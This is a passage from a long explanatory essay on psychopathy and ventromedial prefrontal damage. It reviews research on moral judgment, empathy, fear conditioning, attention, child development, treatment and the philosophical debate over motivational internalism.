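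A separate analysis used questionnaires about what people consider relevant when they judge an act. More psychopathic people gave less weight to whether anyone was harmed (r = −0.26) or treated unfairly (r = −0.17), and slightly less to authority and purity. Someone can know that an act hurts people and not think it matters much, so this isn't ignorance in the usual sense.

Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopathic people have at most subtle differences in moral judgment. But the dilemmas they pooled have a flaw that could hide a larger difference.

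### Why the same answer can mean different things

In the footbridge dilemma, pushing the stranger breaks a moral rule, saves more lives and requires the person to act. Someone who says he would push might care about the number of lives, not mind breaking the rule, or be quick to act. To separate these possibilities, some researchers use several versions of each dilemma. In some versions the harmful act does more harm than good, and in others the moral rule requires action instead of forbidding it.

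They then fit a model with three numbers. C is the probability that a person decides by the consequences. If he doesn't, N is the probability that he follows the moral norm. If he does neither, I is the probability that he does nothing. When an act breaks a norm but does more good than harm,

chance of acting = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Someone who decides by the consequences will refuse an act that does more harm than good, so the C at the start drops out. Suppose Ann has a C of 0.5 and an N of 0.6, Ben has a C of 0.2 and an N of 0, and both have an I of 0.5.

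| Situation | Ann's chance of killing | Ben's chance of killing |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one person does more good than harm | 60% | 60% |
| Killing one person does more harm than good | 10% | 40% |

A standard dilemma does not distinguish Ann, who cares about both lives and rules, from Ben, who cares little about lives and not at all about rules.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of studies that used this model, found that psychopathic people are more like Ben. Psychopathy was correlated with lower sensitivity to norms (−0.45), a link about three times as strong as the overall figure from Marshall and colleagues. It was also correlated with slightly lower sensitivity to consequences (−0.15), so psychopathic people don't give more weight to the greater good than others do. Their preference for doing nothing was slightly weaker too (−0.16).

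Most of the participants were ordinary people who filled in questionnaires online, and few would score near the PCL-R threshold, so the results may not apply to psychopathic prisoners. Someone who readily admits to being callous may also readily admit that he would kill someone, which would strengthen the correlation.

In one of the studies, some participants said whether they personally found each act acceptable, and others said whether society would. Psychopathic people's lower sensitivity to norms seemed to come partly from different personal standards and partly from a poorer grasp of what society expects. If they knew society's norms as well as anyone and merely rejected them, psychopathy should have affected only the personal answers. On this evidence, "they know but don't care" is too simple, even if most psychopathic people can say that murder and theft are wrong.

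### What EVR still knew

EVR, the patient who went bankrupt after his operation, was already an adult with a good grasp of social life when his vmPFC was damaged. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested how much of this social knowledge he had kept. They asked him, for instance, to think of ways to calm a spouse after breaking a flowerpot, to describe what might happen after a bank clerk hands over too much money, and to plan how someone could make friends in a new neighbourhood. They also gave him a Kohlberg interview about moral dilemmas.

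EVR did at least as well as healthy people. His moral reasoning was between Kohlberg's conventional level, where people appeal to laws and to others' expectations, and the postconventional level, where they appeal to general principles. Most adults never reach the postconventional level. Damasio later recalled that EVR, after listing plenty of sensible options, said he still wouldn't know what to do.

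But EVR was only one man, and an unusually intelligent one. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* disputes the claim that such patients keep their social knowledge. The researchers compared 20 patients with vmPFC damage, nine with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy people. Most of the patients were Vietnam veterans with bullet or shrapnel wounds. All three groups answered 37 questions, mainly about cartoons, such as which drawing shows the same feeling as the others. Healthy people averaged 24.6 correct answers, while patients with vmPFC damage on both sides averaged 17.8. Patients with damage elsewhere did not score significantly lower than healthy people.

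The patients had trouble matching emotional expressions and completing cartoon stories, but did not do significantly worse than healthy people at predicting what would happen next in a social situation. EVR had taken only the prediction part of this test, so his normal score doesn't contradict the group's results, and he might have failed the other parts.

The test also doesn't measure moral knowledge. A man who can't tell from a drawing that someone is embarrassed can still know that it's wrong to humiliate people, though he may humiliate someone without noticing. Patients who scored worse also tended to behave worse during testing (r = −0.47 across both patient groups), so some of their bad conduct may come from missing cues rather than ignoring what they know.

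### Footbridges and failed poisonings

In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and their colleagues gave 50 scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 patients with other brain damage and 12 healthy people. The vmPFC patients answered normally when the harm was impersonal. They also rejected plainly selfish violence, such as throwing an unpleasant boss off a building, unlike the patients injured early in life whom Taber-Thomas and colleagues later tested. But they were much more willing than the other two groups to harm someone directly to save others, for instance by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find villagers in hiding.

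Other teams have replicated this result, according to Schneider and Koenigs. One team also found that vmPFC patients had weaker skin responses, a measure of sweating, than others did when accepting such harm. The usual explanation, much the same as for frontotemporal dementia, is that the patients are less averse to harming someone directly and so decide by the number of lives saved.

But vmPFC patients don't calmly weigh gains and losses in every task. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Rejecting any offer costs money, yet Schneider and Koenigs report that patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, though less often when the money is more immediate. If the patients had a general loss of emotion, they would be expected to reject fewer unfair offers than other people, so they may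 have kept their anger at unfair treatment and lost some of their horror at harming others.

Patients with vmPFC damage also judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more acceptable than other people did. In a typical story, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee, thinking it is poison, but it is sugar. Nobody was hurt, so a person has to imagine the poisoning to find it horrifying. The patients may need prompting before they react to it, as they did with disturbing pictures.

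Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more lenient than other offenders about accidents, in which someone means well but another person gets hurt. Perhaps the victim's suffering bothers them less. Both psychopathic people and vmPFC patients know that poisoning people is wrong, but if both results are right, vmPFC patients give too little weight to bad intentions and psychopathic people give too little weight to bad outcomes.

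All this assumes that we can learn something about people's morality from their answers to dilemmas. In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several are not especially concerned about the greater good in other ways, such as giving money to help people in distant countries. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues had students answer written dilemmas and then face a real one. They could let five mice receive a painful shock, or press a button to shock one other mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. The written answers didn't predict who pressed the button.

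There is also reason to doubt the theory behind many of these studies, that refusing to push comes from quick emotion and pushing from slower reasoning. If the theory were right, distracting or hurrying people should make them less willing to push. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled experiments with 14,003 participants and found no statistically significant effect of this kind. The vmPFC patients' answers are still unusual, but it is much less certain that they give them because they reason normally without emotion.

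### Can someone judge an act wrong and not be moved at all?

Philosophers also argue about people like EVR because they may be counterexamples to motivational internalism, the view that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected. According to internalists, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to return a lost wallet must be at least a little motivated to return it, though laziness or greed may win. If she has no motivation at all, she doesn't really think she ought to. Externalists reply that the motivation comes from something separate, such as a wish to be good, which most people happen to have. They often ask us to imagine an amoralist, who fully understands that stealing is wrong but doesn't care at all, because internalism is false if such a person is possible.

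In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that there are amoralists, people who make moral judgments but aren't motivated by them. Her examples were patients with vmPFC damage. They learned moral language normally, still use it correctly and can reason about moral problems, as EVR did, so she concluded that their moral judgments are real. But their conduct has deteriorated and they don't sweat at disturbing pictures, which she took as a sign that these judgments no longer motivate them.

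The claim that these patients make moral judgments holds up fairly well. Their views on failed attempts to harm someone, and on pushing a person off a footbridge to save others, are unusual. But many healthy people also have unusual moral views, and the patients reject plainly selfish violence as firmly as healthy people do.

The claim that these patients lack motivation is weaker. Sweaty palms are a poor measure of whether someone wants to do the right thing, since people can keep a promise without visible excitement. Most patients injured as adults don't steal or attack people either. In Lockwood and colleagues' experiment, they still made an effort to help a stranger, though less than other people did. Internalists require only some motivation, which these patients evidently have. Their behaviour is a better argument against the stronger view that motivation is always as strong as the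 moral judgment, but nobody asked the participants whether they thought they ought to help.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defended internalism in another way. They distinguished a judgment about a story ("he ought to give the money back") from a judgment about one's own situation ("I ought to give this money back now"). In their view, only the second kind has to motivate the person who makes it. Researchers had tested EVR on stories. He could list solutions but not choose one, so he may never have reached the second kind of judgment in his own life.

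This fits EVR's remark about not knowing what to do, but it fits other cases less well. The patients who knowingly chose bad decks in the gambling task acted against their own understanding, though about money rather than morals. The Swiss blackmailer with frontotemporal dementia said he knew that his threats were illegal, but he may not have thought them wrong. Kennett and Fine's reply is plausible for some patients, but it needs a way to find out what someone judged at the time without relying on what he then did. Otherwise an internalist could explain away any apparent amoralist by saying that he can't really have made the judgment.

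Internalists can also restrict their claim to psychologically normal people. A severely depressed woman may know that she ought to ring her mother and feel no urge to do it, and few people would conclude that she has stopped believing it. On this version, neither brain-damaged patients nor psychopaths are counterexamples. But if "normal" means being moved by one's moral judgments, the claim is true by definition. If it means having a healthy brain and no mental disorder, the claim is probably close to the truth, but externalists can accept it too, because they never denied that most people care about morality.

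Psychopaths look more like the amoralist in philosophers' examples, because many of them do serious harm and show no remorse. Internalists usually say that a psychopath uses the word "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. A prisoner who used the word this way could still pass Aharoni and colleagues' test. The studies of personal standards give internalists some support, since more psychopathic people also personally find more harmful acts acceptable. If a man thinks hitting people is only slightly wrong and is only slightly reluctant to do it, his judgment and his motivation match. Tassy and colleagues' study points the other way, because students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to do certain things but no more likely to call them acceptable.

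Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, argues that the debate has assumed too stark a deficit. Many theories suppose that psychopaths have no moral emotions and therefore can't make moral judgments, which their nearly normal test results seem to refute. If psychopaths instead have weaker emotions than other people, one would expect small differences in judgment, which is roughly what the pooled studies found. Such people could know enough to pass most tests of moral knowledge but care too little for it to restrain them. They would be neither morally blind nor complete amoralists, though an internalist might not call what they know a moral judgment.

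## What is missing in callous children and psychopathic adults?

Most psychopathic adults can say that theft and murder are wrong, and most have roughly average intelligence, so neither ignorance nor low intelligence explains much of their conduct. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: other people's distress affects them too little, they feel too little fear to learn from punishment, or they concentrate so hard on what they want that they take in little else. If the attention explanation is right, psychopathic people may be able to care about others but rarely do so unprompted.

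### Other people's distress

Most toddlers who grab another child's toy and make the child cry find the crying unpleasant. James Blair, who gave psychopathic offenders the moral/conventional test, thinks experiences like this teach children not to hurt people. The victim's fear or sadness acts as a punishment, and after enough incidents the thought of grabbing feels bad in itself. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* summarises Blair's account, in which this learning depends on the amygdala to combine information about the act with information about the distress.

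A standard formula for this kind of learning shows why a weak response to distress could matter so much. If V is how bad the act feels, each incident changes it by

change in V = α × (λ − V)

Here λ is how unpleasant the child finds the victim's distress, and α is how fast she learns. Suppose α is 0.2 and V starts at 0. After ten incidents, V reaches about 8.9 if λ is 10, but only 1.8 if λ is 2. In the second case V never goes above 2, however many incidents follow, because the child learns at a normal rate but finds the distress only slightly unpleasant. Blair's account therefore combines parts of the two hypotheses about where values come from. Children do learn to care about hurting others, but to learn this they need to find others' distress unpleasant, and intelligence doesn't supply that reaction.

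In 1997 Blair's team tested 18 psychopathic offenders and 18 others. The psychopathic men sweated less than the others when they saw pictures of people in distress, but about as much when they saw threatening pictures. This suggests a specific problem in responding to other people's distress, since a general lack of emotion would have weakened both responses.

Brain scans give the account some support in children. Lockwood, Sebastian and colleagues (2013), in *Association of Callous Traits with Reduced Neural Response to Others’ Pain*, scanned 37 boys with conduct problems and 18 without while the boys judged whether photographs showed a hand or a foot. Some of the photographs showed painful situations. The boys with conduct problems responded less to these in regions that are active both when people feel pain and when they see others in pain, including the anterior insula, and the more callous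 boys among them had weaker responses. The two groups had average IQs of 101 and 103, so low intelligence can't explain the difference.

Callousness and bad behaviour can be linked to opposite brain responses. In one of the regions, the anterior cingulate cortex, boys with worse conduct problems responded more strongly once the researchers controlled for callousness. Several studies in *Attentional Orientation Patterns toward Emotional Faces* found that the amygdala responded weakly to frightened faces in antisocial youths with high callous-unemotional (CU) traits, but strongly in those with low CU traits. A study that combines the two groups may therefore find no difference between antisocial youths and others.

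*Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems* (Berluti, Ploe and Marsh, 2023) pooled 23 brain-scanning studies with 606 antisocial youths and 459 others. In the antisocial youths, the right amygdala responded more weakly to both unpleasant pictures and frightened faces. But these responses were unrelated to CU traits, although Blair's account predicts that the most callous children respond least. The test was crude because it used only each study's average CU score.

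Callous children also have trouble recognising fear and sadness in faces and voices. In 2006 Mark Dadds and his colleagues found that boys with high CU traits recognised fear much better if someone told them to look at the eyes. Perhaps the boys can respond to fear but don't look where it shows. The evidence that psychopathic adults have trouble with fearful faces is less consistent. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compared 21 psychopathic offenders with 43 others and found no sign that the psychopathic group processed fearful faces differently.

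Losing the amygdala doesn't by itself make someone callous, which is awkward for any explanation of psychopathy based on the amygdala. *Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents* lists parallels that Blair and colleagues have drawn between psychopathic people and patients with amygdala damage. Both groups learn fear poorly and have trouble recognising it in others. But the best-known of these patients, a woman called S.M., lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease and is friendly and law-abiding. She may have learned to care about others before the disease destroyed her amygdalae, probably in late childhood. Or psychopathy may affect only some of the amygdala's functions.

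### Fear and punishment

The American psychologist David Lykken proposed in 1957 that psychopaths are less afraid than other people. People feel afraid when they expect something bad, and the fear makes them avoid it. A boy who isn't afraid of being shouted at has less reason to stop hitting his sister, and parents who rely on punishment will have trouble teaching him to behave. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* traces the focus on fear to the observation that psychopathic offenders are especially likely to reoffend, as if the threat of further punishment meant little to them.

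Lykken sounded a buzzer and then gave people an electric shock. After a few repetitions most people sweat at the buzzer alone, but according to *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, psychopathic people sweated less. Lykken also had them learn a maze by pressing levers. At each step one lever was correct and one of the wrong ones gave a shock. The psychopathic people learned the maze about as well as others did but were worse at avoiding the shocks.

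A German team led by Niels Birbaumer repeated the conditioning experiment in a brain scanner in 2005, with ten psychopathic offenders and ten healthy men. Some faces signalled painful pressure. The psychopathic men could say which faces these were but showed little sign of dreading the pain. They didn't sweat when they saw the faces, and the brain regions that responded in the healthy men didn't respond in the psychopathic men. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* also found weak fear learning in highly psychopathic criminals, and it was weakest in those with high scores on the affective part of Hare's checklist.

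However, not all psychopathic people lack fear. Researchers often separate "primary" psychopaths, who have little anxiety, from "secondary" ones, who are anxious and impulsive. Lykken's theory fits primary psychopaths best, yet *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* reports that the primary group learned fear well and the secondary group learned it poorly. In both groups, amygdala activity differed more between danger and safety cues than it did in the comparison group, the opposite of what most researchers would have predicted.

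Perhaps the fear arises but doesn't restrain behaviour. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* compared 15 violent offenders with 18 other men. Signals of something unpleasant normally make people hold back, even from an unrelated action, but men with stronger psychopathic tendencies held back less. The amygdala again responded more in these men. Both studies suggest that people with psychopathy can have a strong brain response to danger.

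Low fear alone also doesn't seem to make someone cruel, since many bold people are kind. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska followed toddlers and found that timid ones developed a stronger conscience when their mothers disciplined them gently. Gentle discipline made little difference to fearless toddlers, who did better when they had a close, responsive relationship with their mothers. A fearless child can therefore learn to behave well for reasons other than fear.

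### Narrow attention

Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, noticed that psychopathic prisoners didn't always ignore punishment. In passive-avoidance tasks, players must learn when not to respond. For example, they may win money by pressing a button for some numbers and lose it by pressing for others. Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2013), in *The interplay of attention and emotion*, note that psychopathic offenders do badly at such tasks when they are pursuing a reward, but do as well as others when their main goal is to avoid punishment.

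Newman and his colleagues infer that psychopathic people can feel fear but overlook threats when they are busy with something else. They compare this to a bottleneck, because psychopathic people who are focused on a goal have trouble taking in other information. For example, a psychopathic burglar searching for jewellery might barely notice that the owner is terrified.

Larson and colleagues tested 24 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others, with average IQs of 100 and 102. On each trial the men saw a coloured box and a letter. A red box meant a shock might follow, and a green one meant they were safe. In some rounds they had to report the box's colour, and in others whether the letter was a capital. The psychopathic men had a weaker amygdala response to the threat than the others only when they had to report on the letter and it appeared first, a fifth of a second before the box. When they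 had to report the colour, the two groups had similar amygdala responses.

An earlier study of 87 prisoners used the same arrangement and found the same pattern, measuring startle reactions instead of scanning brains (*Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*). Such a precise result is hard to explain if psychopathic people simply have little fear.

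*The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) pooled 94 samples with 7,340 participants to test Newman's broader theory that psychopathic people have trouble adjusting what they are doing. The average correlation was a modest 0.20, and positive results may have been more likely to be published. Smith and Lilienfeld also found that the theory conflicts with several well-replicated findings about psychopathy. The theory's defenders replied that the analysis confused the theory with the tasks used to test it, but they agreed on the size of the average effect.

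The attention theory also can't easily explain deliberate cruelty. A robber who threatens a shopkeeper with a knife needs him to be afraid, and watches his face to see whether the threat is working. The shopkeeper's fear is then at the centre of the robber's attention, so on this theory the robber should react to it as other people do.

### Empathy on request

The neuroscientist Harma Meffert and her colleagues tested whether empathy, too, depends on attention. According to the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013), the participants lay in a scanner and watched films of two hands touching in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. The researchers then asked them to empathise with the people in the films and showed the films again. Finally, a researcher touched or hit the participants' hands in similar ways, to locate the brain regions that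 process such experiences.

During the first viewing, the 18 psychopathic offenders had weaker responses than healthy men in brain regions involved in touch, movement and emotion. When the researchers asked them to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. The Groningen article suggests that the offenders can empathise but do so less automatically.

That is a small study, and similar brain activity doesn't guarantee a similar feeling. A man might vividly imagine what the pain is like without minding that someone else is in it. Shane and Groat (2018) raise this possibility in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* and report a broader test. They showed unpleasant pictures to 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom reached the usual threshold for psychopathy. When these 15 simply watched, their brains responded less than other people's. When they tried to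 feel more, activity increased in several regions linked to emotion. They rated their emotions as stronger too, though people who have just tried to feel more may say they succeeded even if they didn't.

A larger study had a less encouraging result. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, showed 121 prisoners photographs of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The psychopathic men responded typically when they imagined the accidents happening to themselves, but not when they imagined them happening to someone else. In the latter case, men with higher scores on Hare's Factor 1 had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula. The instructions may explain part of the conflict with Meffert's results, since picturing a stranger's accident is less demanding than trying to share the stranger's feelings.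 Dolan (2021), in *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective*, reports another study in which psychopathic people responded less when they took the perspective of someone who was afraid.

"Psychopaths have no empathy" is therefore too strong, at least if it means that they can't respond to other people's pain. But moral motivation mostly has to work without instructions. When a man is about to hit his girlfriend, nobody is there to tell him to imagine how she'll feel. If he never imagines it unprompted, she is no safer than if he couldn't. The difference matters more for treatment, because it may be easier to get someone to use an ability he already has than to give him a new one.

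It is also unclear why psychopathic people respond less on their own. They may not notice distress because their attention is narrow. Or they may notice it but not respond because it doesn't matter to them, in which case their lack of concern causes the inattention. Shane and Groat mention both possibilities, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

### Callous boys and autistic boys

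Autistic children can also seem uncaring, but apparently for a different reason. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 21 boys with conduct problems and high CU traits, 21 autistic boys, 23 boys with conduct problems alone and 31 ordinary boys, all aged 9 to 16. The boys read about situations in which they hurt another child to get something, and rated how much they would care about the results. Those with high CU traits cared less than the ordinary boys about the victim's feelings and more about being the boss. Compared with the autistic boys, they also said they would feel less bad about what they had done. The autistic boys' answers were similar to the ordinary boys'.

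The researchers then tested whether the boys could work out what other people think. In one story a girl secretly sees a boy hide some chocolate, and the question is where the boy thinks she will look for it. All the callous boys who took this test got full marks, while the autistic boys did slightly worse. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind or cognitive empathy, and contrast it with affective empathy, which means sharing or being moved by other people's feelings. On these results, callous boys mainly lack affective empathy and autistic boys mainly lack cognitive empathy, which would be a double dissociation.

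However, the chocolate story was so easy that almost everyone did well. In a harder test, the boys described cartoons in which two triangles seemed to trick or coax each other. The ordinary boys averaged 13.8, the callous boys 12.3 and the autistic boys 11.2, and the callous boys didn't differ reliably from either of the other groups. The callous boys had an average IQ of 87, compared with 100 in the ordinary group, but the differences in caring remained after the researchers allowed for IQ.

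Other studies of callous children and psychopathic adults have found some weakness in cognitive empathy, as the pooled theory-of-mind results showed. Sun, Plate and colleagues (2024), in *Childhood conduct problems and parent–child talk during social and nonsocial play contexts*, recorded 79 children aged five and six playing games with a parent at home. Those with higher CU traits used fewer words such as "think" and "know". Callous children and psychopathic adults seem to have a larger deficit in feeling than in understanding, but probably have some deficit in both.

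The general contrast with autism also appears in adults. Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting empathy*, studied 110 people from the community and found that psychopathic traits were associated with difficulty sharing emotions, while autistic traits were associated with difficulty taking another person's perspective.

Autism and callousness can occur together, but questionnaires may exaggerate how often they do. In *Callous–unemotional traits in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, 51% of 92 autistic teenagers scored above a cut-off that should pick out about 6% of the general population. Only 17% of these high scorers had serious conduct problems. The questionnaire had just six items, including hiding one's feelings and not keeping the same friends, both of which an autistic teenager might do without being callous.

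### From infancy to adulthood

Some possible signs appear long before a child can be cruel on purpose. In a British study from 2015, Rachael Bedford and her colleagues showed five-week-old babies a face and a red ball. Babies who preferred to follow the ball had slightly higher CU traits at two and a half. Yu Gao, Adrian Raine and their colleagues studied how well nearly 1,800 three-year-olds in Mauritius had learned to fear a tone that came before an unpleasant noise. As a group, those who had criminal convictions by age 23 had shown no sign of learning this fear. Neither sign is nearly reliable enough to identify a future psychopath, and the second predicted crime, which has many causes besides psychopathy.

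Genes account for part of the variation in CU traits. In a British study of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and her colleagues estimated in 2005 that genes explained about two thirds of the difference between children with extremely high CU traits and other children. Adoption studies can separate genes from upbringing more directly. In 2016 Luke Hyde and his colleagues found that adopted toddlers were more callous if their biological mothers had been seriously antisocial, even though the children had little or no contact with them. But this link disappeared when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise and encouragement.

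This matters for the two hypotheses about where values come from. A child can inherit a tendency to callousness from someone who never taught it to her, but whether it develops also depends on how her parents treat her. Sun and colleagues cite other research that links CU traits to a lack of parental warmth. Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013) call the idea that psychopaths are "born, not made" oversimplified, though they find the evidence on abuse and neglect equivocal.

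The traits are fairly stable over a few years of childhood but much less stable over longer periods. Nathalie Fontaine and her colleagues followed more than 9,000 British twins from age seven to twelve. Most had low CU traits throughout, and children whose traits rose or fell outnumbered those whose traits stayed high. In an American study, Donald Lynam and his colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 between boys' psychopathy scores at 13 and at 24. A boy two standard deviations above average at 13 would be expected to score about 0.6 standard deviations above average at 24. He is at greater risk than other boys, but will probably not become a psychopathic adult.

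### What treatment achieves

Parent training is the standard treatment for young children with conduct problems. Parents learn to praise good behaviour, give clear instructions and respond calmly to bad behaviour, often with a short time-out. In 2005 David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported that boys with high CU traits improved as much as other boys while their parents were learning to use rewards, but improved less than the others once time-out was added. We would expect this if punishment bothers them less.

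Eva Kimonis and her colleagues in Australia therefore adapted a programme called Parent–Child Interaction Therapy, in which a therapist coaches the parent through an earpiece during play. The adapted version puts more emphasis on warmth and rewards, and teaches the child to recognise and respond to emotions. In a randomised trial published in 2022, 43 families with a callous child aged three to seven received either the standard or the adapted version. Children in both groups improved about equally during treatment, but three months later those in the adapted group had kept their gains in behaviour better. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the adapted version changes how these children grow up.

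A larger body of evidence suggests that treatment changes conduct more easily than callousness. Samantha Perlstein, Rebecca Waller and their colleagues pooled 60 treatment studies in 2023. The behaviour of children with high CU traits improved about as much as that of other children, but it started out worse and so was still worse after treatment. Treatment in general did not reliably reduce CU traits, but programmes that worked with parents reduced them by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small change for a typical child.

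Adults are harder to treat, but Berg and colleagues find that recent research doesn't support the view that psychopaths are untreatable. The claim that therapy makes them worse comes mainly from one flawed study of a Canadian hospital programme in the 1960s and 1970s. Patients there ran much of their own therapy, and some spent days locked naked in a small room together or took LSD, so the programme's poor result is weak evidence about ordinary therapy.

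In Wisconsin, Michael Caldwell and his colleagues studied violent young offenders with psychopathic features at a centre that offered intensive treatment and frequent small rewards. Similar youths who received the usual treatment elsewhere were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence in the next two years. The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Newman's colleagues have also trained psychopathic prisoners on computer tasks that required them to notice information they would normally miss. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fearlessness in Psychopathy* page describes the results as promising but preliminary.

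### Is psychopathy one condition?

Some researchers think the search for a missing part is mistaken. In 2021, Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and a colleague compared studies of brain structure in psychopathy with the reviews that summarised them. The reviews left out a large share of the results that showed no difference, which made psychopaths' brains seem much more consistently abnormal than the original studies had found.

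Studies of brain activity conflict too. Larson and colleagues acknowledge that the amygdala responds less in psychopathic people in some experiments and more in others, and conclude that the research shows no reliable deficit. Most participants in these studies have been men, and the results may not hold for women. In *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, female prisoners with higher psychopathy scores had normal levels of brain response to pictures of pain, though activity was coordinated differently across regions. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* did not find a weaker amygdala response in psychopathic women watching one person harm another.

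Defenders can reply that the results conflict because many studies were tiny and used different tasks. If Newman is right, a small change in what participants attend to can also make a deficit appear or vanish. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can always suggest afterwards that participants were attending to the wrong thing. Larger studies that specify the conditions in advance would be more convincing.

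Larsen goes further in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) and argues that decades of research have failed to confirm the main claims about psychopaths, including that they lack empathy and can't be treated. He thinks the diagnosis does more harm than good, especially in courts and prisons, where it can affect how long someone stays locked up. The treatment results and the experiments on prompted empathy support part of his case. But even if psychopaths have some empathy, some people are much more callous than others, and that still needs explaining.

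The diagnosis may not pick out a single group of people. Only four items on Hare's checklist cover the affective traits, so someone who scored zero on those and full marks on the rest would have 32 points, enough to pass the usual threshold. Such a person may not exist, but the scoring allows two people classed as psychopaths to differ greatly. In *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed*, Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2014) attribute much of the confusion about psychopathy to researchers studying it separately from ordinary personality, and try to reconstruct it from traits on which everyone varies.

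Statistical studies cited in *The risks of unconcern* also find that the central traits of psychopathy vary by degree, with no natural boundary between psychopaths and everyone else. The traits can still be real, just as high blood pressure is real without a sharp boundary. But the finding suggests that researchers should measure callousness, fearlessness and impulsiveness separately instead of looking for one deficit behind a total score. A weak response to distress might then explain why some people are callous, and narrow attention might explain why others are reckless, even if neither explains psychopathy as a whole.

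## Do people who lack concern for others still look after their own interests?

Someone who stopped caring about other people but lost nothing else would still look after his own interests well. He would save for retirement, stay out of prison and cheat only when he expected to gain from it. If callous people typically live like this, concern for others seems to be a separate part of the mind that can be lost while the rest works normally. But if they also wreck their own lives, they have lost a capability as well, because looking after oneself over the years takes planning, self-control and learning from mistakes.

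The patient EVR went bankrupt, and most people with ventromedial prefrontal damage acquired in adulthood harm themselves more than others, so they do not pursue their own interests competently. Psychopathic adults are harder to classify.

### Lost jobs and early deaths

Cleckley thought psychopaths were bad at looking after themselves. His list of their characteristics includes poor judgment, failure to learn from experience and failure to follow any life plan. In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly retells Hare's example of a man who stopped for beer on his way to a party and realised he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk back, so he risked years in prison by robbing the nearest petrol station with a heavy piece of wood, seriously injuring the attendant.

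Psychopathic people also tend to do worse at work. In a large American survey, people with more psychopathic traits had lower household incomes and lost their jobs more often. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, pooled studies with nearly 44,000 participants and found that people performed worse in their jobs the more psychopathic they were. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, reports a newer analysis with the same result. But job performance measures how useful someone is to an employer, and an egoist may be happy to do as little as he can get away with. Losing a job is better evidence of imprudence, since an egoist presumably wants the wages.

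Psychopathic offenders also die young. In *Psychopathy and Mortality*, Vaurio, Repo-Tiihonen and colleagues traced 278 Finnish men who had undergone forensic psychiatric examinations between 1984 and 1993, most of them after violent crimes. Of the 100 men who scored 25 or more on Hare's checklist, 44 had died by the end of 2013, nearly five times the roughly nine deaths expected among 100 men of the same ages in the general population. Of the other 178 offenders, 73 had died, about three times the expected 23. The shares who died were similar (44% and 41%), but the psychopathic men were younger, so fewer deaths were expected among them.

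Accidents, suicide, homicide and intoxication caused 28 of the 44 deaths among psychopathic men and 31 of the 73 deaths among other offenders. Alcohol contributed to more than half of the deaths in the psychopathic group. Vaurio, Lähteenvuo and colleagues (2022), in *Female Psychopathy and Mortality*, found about 13 times the expected number of deaths in psychopathic women and six times the expected number in other female offenders. The study included only 16 psychopathic women, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

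All this is good evidence that people with high total scores look after themselves badly, but much weaker evidence that callous people do. The total includes Hare's Factor 2, which consists largely of reckless and irresponsible behaviour, so anyone with a high total is almost bound to have an imprudent past.

### Is immorality a failure of reason?

Some philosophers think this imprudence explains why psychopaths behave immorally. These philosophers are moral rationalists, who hold, as Kant did, that moral requirements are requirements of reason. Sentimentalists hold that morality depends on feelings such as sympathy. Psychopaths seem to be evidence for sentimentalism, because they appear to reason well but feel little for other people.

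The philosopher Shaun Nichols makes this argument using the moral/conventional test. Young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities pass it, but the psychopathic men in Blair's study did badly. If the test mainly required reasoning, Nichols argues, intelligent adults should find it easy. He concludes that psychopaths lack an emotional response. Most people find the thought of hitting someone upsetting, and this makes the rule against hitting seem different from a rule against talking in class.

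Aharoni and colleagues used a better version of the test, and their results weaken Nichols's evidence. He could still be right about why psychopaths hurt people, even if they can tell moral rules from conventions.

Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that psychopaths reason poorly about what to do. As Wonderly explains, Maibom thinks they often fail to take the steps their goals require or to adjust their plans to foreseeable consequences. They also have trouble with Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Maibom attributes these failures to poor attention, an inflated view of their own abilities and difficulty changing course after a bad outcome.

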